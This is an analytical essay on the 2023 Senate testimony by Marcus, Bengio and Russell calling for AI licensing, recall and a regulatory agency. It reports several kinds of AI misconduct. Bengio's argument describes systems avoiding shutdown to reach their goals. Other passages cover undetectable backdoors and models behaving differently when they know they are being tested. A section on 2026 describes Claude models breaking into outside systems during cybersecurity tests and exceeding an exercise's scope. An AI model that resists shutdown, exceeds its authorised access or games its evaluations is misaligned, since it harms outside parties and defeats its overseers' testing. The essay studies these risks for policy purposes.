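# Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell's Senate testimony on licensing AI

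## The two hearings and what each professor asked for

In 2023 three professors urged the United States Senate to put powerful artificial intelligence under public regulators. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a well-known critic of the methods behind modern AI, testified on May 16. Two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, testified on July 25. All three supported licensing, which would require a developer to hold revocable government permission before building, releasing or having access to a covered AI system.

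ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, prompted the hearings. Such chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word by training on enormous amounts of text. By the spring of 2023, OpenAI had released a stronger model, GPT-4, and Microsoft and Google had competing chatbots. No American law required anyone outside a company to examine such a model before its public release.

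### The hearings and the witnesses

Both hearings took place before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member, the senior minority-party senator. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcripts came out in two volumes, both titled *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). The volume for the May hearing is subtitled *Rules for Artificial Intelligence*, and the one for the July hearing is subtitled *Principles for Regulation*.

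A witness's record can have three parts. The first is a prepared written statement, sometimes many pages long. The second is spoken testimony under oath, made up of a short opening statement and answers to senators' questions. The third is written answers to any questions senators send after the hearing. A proposal that a witness worked out on paper is better evidence of what they wanted than a quick "yes" to a senator's leading question, so it helps to keep the three parts separate. The May volume includes written answers from all its witnesses. The July volume lists none, so the printed record for Bengio and Russell consists of their written statements and spoken testimony.

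Blumenthal and Hawley agreed that Congress had acted too late on social media, but they differed somewhat on what to do about AI. By July Blumenthal had concluded that the country needed some kind of regulatory agency, and he listed licensing for companies doing high-risk AI development among the rules with growing bipartisan support. In May Hawley had been doubtful about an agency. He said agencies usually end in regulatory capture, coming to serve the companies they are meant to control. He preferred a private right of action, which would let injured people sue the company themselves. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law leaves gaps, though he wanted to keep lawsuits as one of the tools. He also took the danger of capture seriously. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Marcus described rules so burdensome that only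 the big companies could meet them.

Company witnesses testified alongside the professors at both hearings. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, appeared in May, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, appeared in July. Altman went furthest, proposing a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. Montgomery wanted to regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself. She told Senator Lindsey Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary, conceded that some tools might need a license, and later agreed with Senator Cory Booker that one could imagine a need for a specialized agency. Amodei asked for pre-release review, in which a system must pass outside tests by third parties and the government's own national security experts before its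 wide release. He had no preference between creating a new agency and giving existing ones wider powers. The professors were therefore not proposing licensing to a hostile industry. Senator Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

### The three requests and the reasons behind them

Marcus was worried about products already on the market. He told the senators about a chatbot that had accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a nonexistent Washington Post article as evidence. Another system, available to millions of children, had told a user who claimed to be 13 how to deceive her parents so that she could travel with a 31-year-old man. Marcus turned from technical writing to policy because of "Sydney", the chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023, which urged a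 New York Times journalist to leave his wife. He had expected errors, but he had also expected Microsoft to pull the product, as Meta had pulled an earlier one of its own, and Microsoft did not.

Marcus repeatedly used 100 million people as the threshold for outside review. He argued that a developer might release a system to one million or ten million users, then find and fix its faults, but should not reach 100 million without that review. He had signed the open letter that spring calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but told Hawley he supported it "spiritually, not literally". He wanted a moratorium on deployment instead, until developers had good safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

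Marcus asked for more as the senators questioned him. In his opening statement, which TIME also published, he asked for independent scientists to have access to systems before wide release, as part of a "clinical trial-like safety evaluation". He added that the world might ultimately need something like CERN, the international physics laboratory near Geneva, devoted to AI safety. Those are the requests in the body of his written statement. He mentioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews new medicines, only in his answers, where he also suggested a Cabinet-level organization for AI when Durbin asked which existing agency could cope. His often-quoted "Absolutely" to Graham was an answer to a question about an agency, not about licenses. He connected the two a little later, when he told Senator Mazie Hirono that a developer should have to make a safety case "in order to get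 that license".

In his written answers of June 13, *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) asked for an FDA-like regime, a national AI agency and eventually a global one. He also asked for AI systems to be licensed and watermarked, for a different reason: investigators could then trace a harm to the company liable for it. Such a licence is closer to a number plate than to a drug approval, and a law could require traceability without requiring prior approval. He thought simple registration would be enough for small research releases. Registration is a duty to tell the government that a system, a training run or a large computing facility exists, without needing its approval.

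Marcus also worried about the cost of training a separate model for every country, or for Missouri and California if their rules diverged, so he argued for global coordination. Within the United States, the usual remedy is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Senator Marsha Blackburn raised preemption at the same hearing in connection with online privacy.

Bengio worried about risks further in the future. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for the work on neural networks that led to systems like ChatGPT, and he told the senators that these systems had surprised him. He argued that a system's ability to reach goals is separate from the goals themselves, so anyone who can instruct a capable system can misuse it by replacing a good goal with a bad one. As systems come to accept instructions in plain English, he said, more people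 without expertise could get help with a pathogen or a cyberattack.

His other great fear was loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways that they cannot stop. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) explained that a system can reach the goal it is given only while it is running, so avoiding shutdown could become part of reaching that goal. This is hard to rule out in advance because specifying a goal is like drafting a contract, where nobody can list every circumstance and the other party may follow the letter but ignore the spirit. People mostly find loopholes after someone has exploited them. Such loopholes are a nuisance in a weak system, but Bengio thought that with a system more capable than its operators, there might be only a few chances to get it right. He granted that the most extreme risks were very uncertain but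 argued for prudence because of their size.

Most of his requests are in that written statement. He wanted licenses for the companies and people with access to highly capable systems, independent audits, and registration of models trained with more than a set amount of computation. National regulators would enforce minimum global standards under a treaty and a UN agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The statement refers to "domestic regulators" in general terms. He argued for a single American agency aloud, in the last minutes of the hearing, saying that ten agencies could not present a single position to other countries and that no statute could foresee the rules needed two or three years later.

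Bengio told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the right regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100". He did not think rules would be enough, so he also wanted publicly minded laboratories to work on countermeasures for the remaining risk. He did not explain at the hearing how he derived the figure, so legislators could use it as little more than an indication of how much he expected from regulation.

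Russell, who had worked in AI for over 40 years, was troubled by machines whose objectives nobody knows. In older AI systems, people specified the objective, and the danger was that they would specify the wrong one, as King Midas did with his wish. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, argued that the problem is worse with language models, which learn to imitate human writing. People write to persuade, sell, win office or find a spouse, so a model that imitates them well may also pick up those aims, and something in a conversation may trigger one. His example was again Sydney, which kept returning to its declarations of love when the journalist tried to change the subject to garden rakes.

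Marcus had drawn a lesson from that episode about a company that would not withdraw its product. Russell drew a hypothesis about what goes on inside the model, though he wrote only that models "may be" forming objectives. A single conversation is weak evidence for this, because a program could reproduce the patterns of a love story without pursuing anything. His case for regulation requires only the weaker claim that developers cannot tell what a system is pursuing, since they then cannot promise how it will behave.

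Of the three, Russell changed his requests least between his written statement and his spoken testimony. The written statement has a section on a new US regulatory agency. It also describes licensing providers and registering hardware, software and possibly large training runs as a prerequisite for effective regulation. At the hearing he endorsed third-party testing, licensing, a national agency and an international coordinating body. He also called for recall, an order to withdraw a released system until its developer shows that the fault is fixed. Four days earlier, the leading AI companies had announced voluntary commitments at the White House. Russell pointed out that they had promised only to "give significant attention" to several kinds of unacceptable behavior.

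### How the 2023 forecasts have fared

The three disagreed about how soon AI would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Russell defined as machines that match or exceed human capabilities in every relevant dimension. Marcus said that AGI was not close. "Maybe let's say it's 50 years", he told the Senate Judiciary Committee in passing, during an answer about jobs. Bengio had once expected human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century, but now thought a few years to a couple of decades more plausible. He believed that AI systems still lacked some reasoning ability, but that researchers could be close to supplying it.

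Russell declined to predict when AGI would arrive. He wrote that more data and computing power were unlikely to produce it by themselves, and that several conceptual breakthroughs were still needed, including a way for systems to plan and manage their activity over long periods. Language models had trouble with complex plans, he argued, because they had no memory beyond the text they were processing and could not deliberate at length before producing output.

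Russell's remark about planning no longer describes the leading models. By late 2026 they worked as agents, carrying out long, multi-step software tasks with little human help, which seems to require some ability to plan. Russell had warned against complacency on this point because many research groups were already looking for ways around the weaknesses he listed.

Progress of this kind within three years fits Bengio's range better than Marcus's estimate of fifty years, although skill at software does not show that AGI has arrived, and Marcus's fifty years run until 2073. Russell's doubt about scaling is harder to assess because developers have changed their training methods as well as the size of their models since 2023, so it is unclear what size alone would have achieved.

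Marcus thought AGI was far off but wanted outside review anyway, because the harm he had in mind comes from an unreliable product used by a great many people. Better models could weaken his argument if they stopped inventing accusations and giving bad medical advice, but someone independent would still have to check that they had. Altman, by contrast, told Hirono that licensing was meant for systems approaching AGI, not for what models could do in 2023. Someone who accepts Altman's reasoning and Marcus's forecast could put licensing off for decades.

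Bengio described both present and future risks. He wrote that people could already misuse the systems of 2023, and that biased lending software was already doing unintended harm. Loss of control would require much more capable machines. His urgency came from the fear that these could arrive within five years, when scientists, regulators and international bodies would probably need longer to prepare. Rapid progress since then has strengthened this part of his argument.

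Russell tried to make a case for early preparation that did not depend on when AGI would arrive. In September 1933 Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning, went for a walk and conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Since experts can be that wrong, Russell argued, it is far better to prepare too early than too late. This holds whenever AGI arrives, provided that preparing early does little harm. Altman and Marcus both warned that it might do harm if the rules burdened small companies most and left the market to the largest ones. A senator who shares that worry has reason to consider forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

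## Deciding which systems need a license and what the developer must prove

The three professors differed on which systems should need a license, partly because each wanted to license something different. Marcus wanted to license the release of a product, as the FDA does with medicines. Bengio wanted to license the people and companies with access to the most capable systems, and compared them with airline pilots and holders of security clearances. Russell wanted to license providers, and compared the paperwork with what a restaurant needs to open.

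### Where each proposal draws the line

Marcus's threshold of about 100 million users is the easiest to state. It suits harms that grow with the audience, such as bad medical advice, but his own examples show that it is too high for other harms. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he was frightened by Auto-GPT, an open-source program that let a language model browse the internet and work with source code. He said an outside agency should be satisfied about cybersecurity before anyone released such a product. A tool like that could do damage with a few thousand users. The threshold is also too low for some harmless products. In his written answers, Marcus named GPS routing and traditional search engines, which both have enormous audiences, as AI that poses no particular threat to teenagers. A law that followed all of his testimony would therefore need to consider a system's functions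 as well as its number of users, using a list of risky functions.

Bengio's registration requirement would apply to systems trained with more than a certain amount of computation, called a compute threshold. He based licensing on capability, and wanted only licensed people and organizations to have the source code and trained models of systems "beyond a critical threshold of competency". He gave no number for either threshold. He also wanted regulators to track how broad a system's training data was and how much the system could do in the world, since a system that controls weapons is more dangerous than one that controls a building's heating.

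Russell's proposal had the broadest scope. In addition to licensing and registration, he wanted every AI system to meet basic safety requirements before deployment. His testimony sets no minimum size. Such a law would depend heavily on its definition of AI, and Russell knew that definitions quickly become outdated. The European Union had to add a section on large language models to its draft AI Act, and some member states proposed rewriting the Act's definition of AI.

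Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman to define what a law should cover. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, though Congress would have to change it, probably lowering it as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a capability threshold, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. His examples were models that can manipulate people's behavior or beliefs and models that can help create new biological agents.

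A developer can estimate how much computation training will use before it begins, but can test capabilities only once there is a model to test, and can count users only after release. A duty that begins before training therefore has to be based on computation or something else known in advance.

### Two invented systems

Two hypothetical systems show how much the choice matters. Ledger is a large model that 50,000 business users use through its developer's servers. Pocket is a small open-weight model, meaning its developer has published its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, for anyone to download, run and alter. About 100 million people use Pocket, mostly through other companies' apps.

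By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. If Ledger has one trillion parameters and trained on 50 trillion tokens, its training took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If Pocket has eight billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took about 7 × 10²³.

None of the professors gave a figure for the threshold, so this example uses 10²⁶ operations, from SB 53, a 2025 California law. The law requires developers of the largest models to publish safety information, but not to get a license. Ledger is at about three times the threshold, and Pocket is at about 1/140 of it.

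| Trigger | Ledger | Pocket |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus: outside review before release to about 100 million people | No | Yes, if anyone can count the users |
| Bengio: registration above a compute threshold | Yes | No |
| Bengio: license for access to highly capable systems | Probably | Only if tests show high capability |
| Russell: license for the provider, registration of software | Yes | Yes |
| Russell: possible registration of large training runs | Yes | Probably not |
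| Altman: license above a compute threshold | Yes | No |
| Altman: license above a capability threshold | Depends on tests | Depends on tests |

Marcus's trigger covers Pocket but misses Ledger, where one malicious employee among 50,000 users might get help with a cyberattack. The compute threshold covers Ledger but misses Pocket, which might be too weak to help with a cyberattack and still give millions of people wrong advice about their medicines. Russell's rule covers both systems, but it also applies to almost everyone else who supplies AI.

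Pocket also shows a practical problem with counting users. Its developer cannot see who is running copies, and one download may serve one person or a million. Marcus's idea of fixing faults while the audience is still small depends on the developer controlling the product's spread, and Pocket's developer gave up that control on the first day.

The triggers work better together. Developers could have to register before training if they use enough computation, and to get a license before release depending on the results of capability tests. Popular products could face a further review based on user count, where their developers can measure it. Bengio's plan already has the first two parts, but it has no registration or licensing trigger for a weak system with a huge audience.

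Montgomery proposed regulating uses instead, which would cover both models whenever someone used them for, say, hiring or elections. Senator Hirono objected that a person can ask the same tool for a joke or for material for election fraud. A regulator reviewing a general-purpose model before release does not know what users will ask it to do.

### What the developer must prove

All three professors would make developers show that any system the law covers is safe, but they differed on the standard. Marcus's test was whether the benefits outweigh the harms, while Russell's was whether the system meets stated criteria. Bengio wanted governments to ban powerful systems that are "not convincingly safe".

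Under Marcus's proposal, the developer would write a safety case, and outside scientists would judge whether it dealt with enough of the risks. Ledger's developer might claim that the model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make a pathogen. To support this, it could argue that Ledger doesn't contain the necessary information, and offer the results of tests in which biologists tried to extract it. Or it could concede that Ledger contains the information but argue that safeguards block dangerous requests. It would then need evidence from people who had tried to defeat the safeguards. The reviewers would check, for example, whether the testers had enough time and whether the argument still held if a customer connected Ledger to a service that sells DNA.

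Marcus also wanted reviewers to know what was in the training data. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that if the material in a test was also in a model's training data, its score shows little about how it will handle anything new. An enforcement body would need to inspect the data and run its own tests, though the public would not need to see everything. In his written answers, Marcus said companies should pay for random or periodic audits.

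Bengio asked for documents before training, before deployment and continuously afterwards. They would describe the development process and the safety analysis, so that auditors could check whether a company had followed its own procedures. The early documents matter most for loss of control, because a dangerous model might cause harm inside the company before any customer used it. Marcus's review starts at release, which would be too late to prevent such harm.

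In the same statement, Bengio wrote that no advanced AI system of the time was demonstrably safe against loss of control. An agency that applied his standard of proof literally would have had to refuse all of the strongest systems of 2023, or decide that they were not yet powerful enough to fall under the ban. The ban's reach would therefore depend mostly on the definition of "powerful." He also suggested strict requirements or bans for highly advanced systems built with methods known to risk producing goals of their own, such as reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Developers had already used a form of it to make ChatGPT more polite and accurate.

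Russell was the most willing to accept that some products would never reach the market. He wrote that providers in other regulated industries have to show that their products meet the safety criteria, and added, "If that's not possible, so be it." Under his criteria for AI, a system could not copy itself, break into other computers, defame real people or help with biological or chemical weapons. He also suggested a rule against revealing secrets from the training data. Each provider would have to demonstrate that it could shut down the system and all its copies.

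He called these requirements necessary but not sufficient. Nobody could yet write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that pose an existential risk, or identify the earlier systems whose further development could lead to one. AI developers also had no approved safe design to copy, whereas builders of nuclear reactors do. A license under his rules would certify that a system had met the known requirements, which might not cover the worst dangers.

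Even a simple criterion can be hard to prove a system meets. Suppose testers hold three million varied conversations with Pocket and find no defamation. If those conversations are a fair sample of real use, the testers can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in a million. But if 100 million users each have ten conversations a day, a rate just under that limit would still produce nearly 1,000 defamatory conversations every day. Testing by sample can support a maximum failure rate but can't show that a system never fails, so a law would have to set the rate it tolerates.

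Russell hoped for mathematical guarantees. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that nuclear designers once had to show that a plant would have no more than one major core accident in 10,000 years, and that the standard had since risen to one in 10 million years. They could show this because they understood their materials and designs. He thought that understanding of AI was still at a very early stage.

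### The comparison with drug approval

AI ethicists had discussed an "FDA for AI" well before the 2023 hearings, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency for AI and Other Digital Things*. Marcus said he gravitated toward the FDA model as at least part of the answer, but added that he was no expert on agencies.

A company first studies a new drug in the laboratory and in animals, then needs the FDA's clearance to begin trials in people. The first phase is usually used to find safe doses in a few dozen volunteers. The second tests the drug in a larger group of patients, often up to several hundred, and the third usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. The company submits the results to the agency, whose scientists decide whether there is substantial evidence that the drug works and whether its benefits outweigh its risks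 for the use on the label. The company may not market the drug until the FDA approves it.

Marcus's plan resembles drug approval in that the company pays for the evidence, outsiders judge it, and the product reaches more people in stages. The comparison holds even if nobody understands how large language models work inside. Doctors have used effective drugs for decades without knowing exactly how they work, because trials can show what a drug does to patients even when its mechanism is unclear.

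The comparison with drugs is weaker here because drug approval covers a fixed substance with a stated use, while a general-purpose model has many uses and its developer may change it every few weeks. Marcus gave the example of OpenAI's plugins, which connected ChatGPT to other services and, he said, led an outside programmer to build Auto-GPT within weeks. An agency that had approved the chatbot would not have examined the new combination. A law would need to specify which changes require a new safety case, including changes that someone other than the developer makes.

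Drug trials also mainly measure harm to the people who take the drug. Ledger's most dangerous user might be satisfied with it while other people are harmed. Some harms appear only when a system influences a whole population, as Russell feared with social media algorithms that shift the opinions of hundreds of millions of people together. A trial with 3,000 willing users would miss both kinds of harm. To assess these risks, the agency would need specialists to try to misuse the system, as well as studies of its wider effects.

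### What testing can establish

Amodei told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023 that the science of testing AI was in its infancy. He said developers could not easily find all of a system's bad behaviors without first deploying it widely, which creates the risk. He warned that without good measurement, regulation would be "a rubber stamp". Anthropic had spent months with biosecurity experts examining what its models could contribute to a biological attack. Blumenthal contrasted this with a company that had apparently given the same job to graduate students, and asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed a high level of expertise, but he cared more that the rules could change when a trusted test turned out to be misleading.

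Russell's written testimony gives two examples of faults that testing can miss. His research group had found that an average human player could beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human by playing in an unusual but legal style. Years of excellent results had not revealed this weakness. Other researchers had shown that whoever trains a neural network can insert a backdoor, a hidden trigger for a chosen output, that nobody can detect afterwards. Both results support Bengio's call for early documentation, because a reviewer who sees only the finished model may be unable to find such faults.

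Testing has advanced since 2023. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have examined some leading models before release, under voluntary agreements, and developers now publish results on whether their models can help with biological weapons or hacking. But newer models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave outside it. A licensing agency could demand far more evidence in 2026 than in 2023, but it would still have to decide how much doubt about a model's safety to accept.

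### Market power and paperwork

An expensive license protects the companies that already have one. Marcus feared a "technocracy combined with oligarchy", in which a few companies shape what people believe. Altman expected that only a few companies would build the leading models anyway because of the cost, and he saw an advantage in regulators having fewer developers to watch.

Bengio proposed that a substantial fraction of licensed organizations be bound, through public funding or a duty to serve the global public good, to spread the benefits of AI. This would put some powerful systems under the control of organizations other than profit-seeking companies. But in 2023 Bengio put the cost of training a large model at around $100 million, so without public funds these organizations might be licensed to build systems they could not afford.

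Russell pointed out that an American restaurant needs about ten permits, plus government-mandated training for every employee, and that about 50,000 new restaurants still open each year. He also joked that sandwiches face far more regulation than AI. His figures show that an industry with many small firms can function under permit requirements, so the comparison is strongest for simple licensing and registration. It is less useful for judging the cost of a safety case, because a health inspector knows what a clean kitchen looks like and can check one quickly, while an AI developer may have to pay specialists for months of work on questions without settled answers. For full safety cases, Altman's suggestion of a lighter regime for less capable models better addresses the burden of compliance, although he admitted that a smaller model can still cause great harm.

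### Open-weight models

Pocket's developer would have a good case for publishing the model's parameters. Open release lets independent scientists study a model and lets small companies build on it without a large company's permission. Bengio had supported open source throughout his career, and said that only a tiny minority of the code people shared was dangerous. Amodei did not think small and medium open models were seriously dangerous, and considered the risks from those released by July 2023 relatively limited. But he was describing the models of that time, and a model that counts as small in 2026 can do things only the largest could do then.

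The case against open release is that nobody can undo it. Amodei told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a company running a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, cut off a user or change the model, but can do none of this with copies on other people's computers. Bengio added that someone with little money can retrain a published model for a harmful purpose, such as producing disinformation, because the original training is already paid for. Blumenthal gave an example of harm that didn't require a highly capable model. A group had adapted Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make sexual images of people without their consent.

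Bengio's immediate advice was to stop releasing large pretrained models, and he wanted governments to define which systems were too dangerous to publish. Russell also suggested liability, comparing an open release to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets with a label advising customers not to put too much of it in one place. Both approaches would still allow the release of harmless models. But an open-weight model has to be reviewed before its first release, even if few people are expected to use it, and requiring that review for every student's small model would be hard to justify. A quick capability test could identify the few models that need closer examination.

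Licensing would not stop a developer who ignored the law or worked abroad. Russell conceded that policing the spread of software seemed "essentially impossible", and suggested controlling hardware instead, because only a handful of manufacturers can make advanced chips. Computers could be built to run only programs that carried an authorized producer's signature or, eventually, a proof of safety that the machine could check itself. He called the change "a huge lift" and thought that requiring proofs would avoid the need for cumbersome licensing authorities. If computers checked signatures, someone would still have to decide which producers to authorize. Safety proofs would need a precise definition of safety, and Russell had said nobody knew how to write one for existential risk.

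## Monitoring and recall after release, and the agency in charge

Amodei told the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2023 that at least one system would probably pass its safety tests and then turn out to be unsafe, so regulators needed a way to recall or modify systems already in use. The three professors also wanted developers' duties to continue after release. Marcus asked for an agency to monitor the market, Russell for recalls, and Bengio for controls on what people can ask of a system and what it can do.

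### Monitoring

When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific rules in plain English, Marcus called for a "nimble monitoring agency" that would follow systems after release, with "authority to call things back". A month later, in *Controlling AI*, Marcus (2023) added that independent outsiders should audit every large-scale deployment, but he did not specify what they would measure. He had also told the Senate Judiciary Committee that some of the tools did not exist yet, including good ones for labeling misinformation and probably for detecting a wide rise in cybercrime. The agency would therefore have to do some research early on.

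Bengio wanted semi-automated screening of requests to powerful systems, to catch any that could lead to terrorism or increase the AI's own power. Companies could already do some of this in 2023. Altman said OpenAI could detect someone generating misleading tweets in bulk, even if a single such tweet was acceptable, and that it kept business customers' data for 30 days for safety enforcement.

A provider has to keep records to spot such patterns, but at the July hearing Russell asked for a guarantee that AI systems would completely forget each conversation. A law could exempt short-term safety records, but Congress would have to decide how long providers may keep them.

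Bengio also wanted limits on what highly capable systems can do through the internet or specialized tools. Marcus thought online search was probably acceptable but worried about systems that could order equipment or chemicals. Such limits would have been a small burden on companies in 2023, when Amodei thought programs like Auto-GPT were not very effective at acting online. Companies now sell models largely for their ability to act, so a law would have to specify which actions need a person's approval.

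Screening would not work on Pocket, the invented open-weight model from the previous section, because no provider sees its users' requests.

### Russell's recall rule

Under Russell's rule, a recall starts with a violation, such as breaking into another computer or defaming a real person. He said that reporting had to come before any involuntary recall. Blumenthal noted that the Federal Aviation Administration collects reports of accidents and incidents, while AI companies had no duty to report anything. All three July witnesses nodded when he asked whether the companies should have that duty.

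Russell set no minimum number of violations for taking a system off the market. His written statement describes ChatGPT's false accusations against several people, including an Australian mayor and a radio host who was suing OpenAI. Read literally, his rule would have removed ChatGPT as soon as it took effect. Russell might have accepted that, since he told the senators that a language model's lack of any notion of truth was "no excuse". A more workable law might allow a low rate of defamation but no computer break-ins.

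Next, the developer withdraws the system immediately and may also pay a fine. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, complained that many consumers ignore product recalls. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the company can avoid this problem by cutting off every user at once. But a sudden cutoff would disrupt any businesses that depend on Ledger, the other invented model, for their daily work. In a car recall, the manufacturer usually repairs the vehicle and the owner keeps it. Amodei's suggestion of recalling or modifying a system could allow a similar repair.

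The system can then return to the market only if the developer shows that the system will never repeat the violation. Russell did not say who would judge the proof, or whether a company could avoid the process by releasing a slightly retrained model under a new name. A statute could close that loophole by extending the recall to every model derived from the faulty one.

Russell proposed a shutdown requirement for emergencies, which he took from guidelines by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group. The mechanism would have to stop both the system and any active programs it had created. Providers would have to use it when they detected certain conditions, such as self-replication. At the hearing, Russell added breaking into other computers to these conditions.

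### Would fear of recall lead to understanding?

Russell argued that recall would give companies a strong incentive to understand their systems, because a company that could not prove its product safe might go out of business. He said a company that could not understand its product would have to redesign it.

Microsoft's handling of Sydney is a reason to doubt that the threat of recall would lead companies to research why their models misbehave. According to Russell, Microsoft responded to the chatbot's declarations of love by limiting conversations to five prompts and then clearing its memory. This prevented long, strange conversations but didn't explain why the model had them. A company facing recall would be tempted to use a similar patch because it is faster and cheaper than research. Recall would therefore encourage research only if the agency required more proof than a new filter and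 a week of clean tests.

Fear of recall could also discourage companies from looking for violations. In American aviation, a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can often avoid the penalty. An AI law could likewise be more lenient about faults a company reports than about faults it hides.

The threat of recall also has to be believable. If every leading model had the same fault, enforcing the rule would shut down the whole industry, and companies might expect that no agency would enforce it. Russell's argument is more convincing when competitors have avoided the fault, because the agency can then recall one product without depriving the public of the technology, and the competitors gain that product's customers.

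### The 2026 break-ins during testing

In 2026 AI models gained unauthorized access to other computer systems, one of the behaviors on Russell's list. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models did this to other organizations during cybersecurity tests. One outside partner had built all the tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the real internet. As is standard in such tests, they ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that released models have. OpenAI had disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

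In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the safeguards off and internet access deliberately turned on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

Russell wrote in his 2023 testimony that a system that exhibits unacceptable behavior should be withdrawn from the market. He did not address accidents during testing, so applying his rule to them is an interpretation, but he also did not limit where the behavior occurs, so a break-in during a test could count. Recall could not have helped with one of the four Anthropic incidents, in January 2026, because it involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that was not on sale. An agency with licensing powers could still have blocked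 the release of that version's successor.

If the model was already on sale, its developer could argue that the system tested without safeguards differed from the product. The agency could reply that the safeguards only suppressed a tendency the product still had, and that anyone who bypassed them could bring it out.

The shutdown duty fits better, at least as Russell put it at the hearing. He wanted a kill switch that providers must use if a system breaks into other computers. That duty would apply whether or not the system had been sold, but it works only if someone notices the break-in. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, but missed the January incident, which it discovered only in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases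 as serious.

A law that covered such cases would need duties that start before release. It could require developers to isolate their tests from the internet, monitor them, and promptly report break-ins to the agency and the victims. Of the professors' proposals, Bengio's limits on internet access come closest to this, because they apply to what a system can do, whether or not it is for sale.

The cases also show how hard it would be to prove that a fault will not recur. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two problems in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. An inspector can check whether a test environment is now isolated, but the problems in the models are harder to rule out. Even if a retrained model completed another 43 runs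 without a violation, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

More runs would reduce that figure only if the model behaves the same way outside tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and the British institute disagreed about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested.

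### A new agency or the existing ones

Marcus told Durbin that existing bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission could deal with parts of the problem, but he wanted a Cabinet-level organization. He said there were many risks, and keeping up with them would take technical expertise, coordination and full-time attention. The organization's head would have direct access to the president, but its policy could change with each administration. Welch preferred an independent commission, like those Congress had created for the railroads and Wall Street.

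Russell gave four reasons for a new agency. It would bring AI expertise into the federal government, and it could write rules faster than Congress could pass laws. It would also help the United States take part in international coordination, which would be difficult if many agencies shared responsibility. Finally, he thought the United States would eventually need one because he expected AI to produce most of the country's economic output. This last reason is the weakest argument for acting early, since it depends on a forecast and gives little basis for deciding when to begin.

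Montgomery did not want to delay action on current harms while the government built something new. She said that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields, and that a lender that discriminates is responsible whether it used an AI tool or a person. Senator Chris Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed, and she agreed.

Her approach suits lending and hiring, but it assigns no one to inspect a developer's test environment, where the 2026 break-ins started. Senator Booker pointed out that several federal agencies regulate cars, for example on emissions and safety. AI regulation could be divided similarly, with a new agency overseeing the most capable models and existing agencies overseeing particular uses.

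### Rule-making after Loper Bright

Russell's argument about speed needs amending because of the Supreme Court's June 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. For forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Under the decision, judges must interpret the statute themselves, and they may consider the agency's view but need not accept it. At oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan, who later dissented, used AI as an example of a subject on which Congress would leave gaps because it could not see far ahead.

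If Congress required licenses for "powerful AI systems" without defining the phrase, a developer could sue when the agency later applied it to a new kind of product. Before 2024 the agency needed only a reasonable interpretation to win, but now the court has to agree that the agency's interpretation is the best one.

Congress can avoid much of this trouble by delegating the decision explicitly. The Court recognized that a statute may authorize an agency to define a term or fill in details, within constitutional limits. Congress could direct the agency to set the compute threshold and revise it every year, or to add behaviors to the recall list when it finds that they endanger the public. Bengio praised a Canadian bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, that stated broad objectives and left them to be defined by regulation. The bill lapsed in 2025. An American version would need to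 state the agency's powers more clearly, because broad objectives alone would leave judges to decide the extent of those powers.

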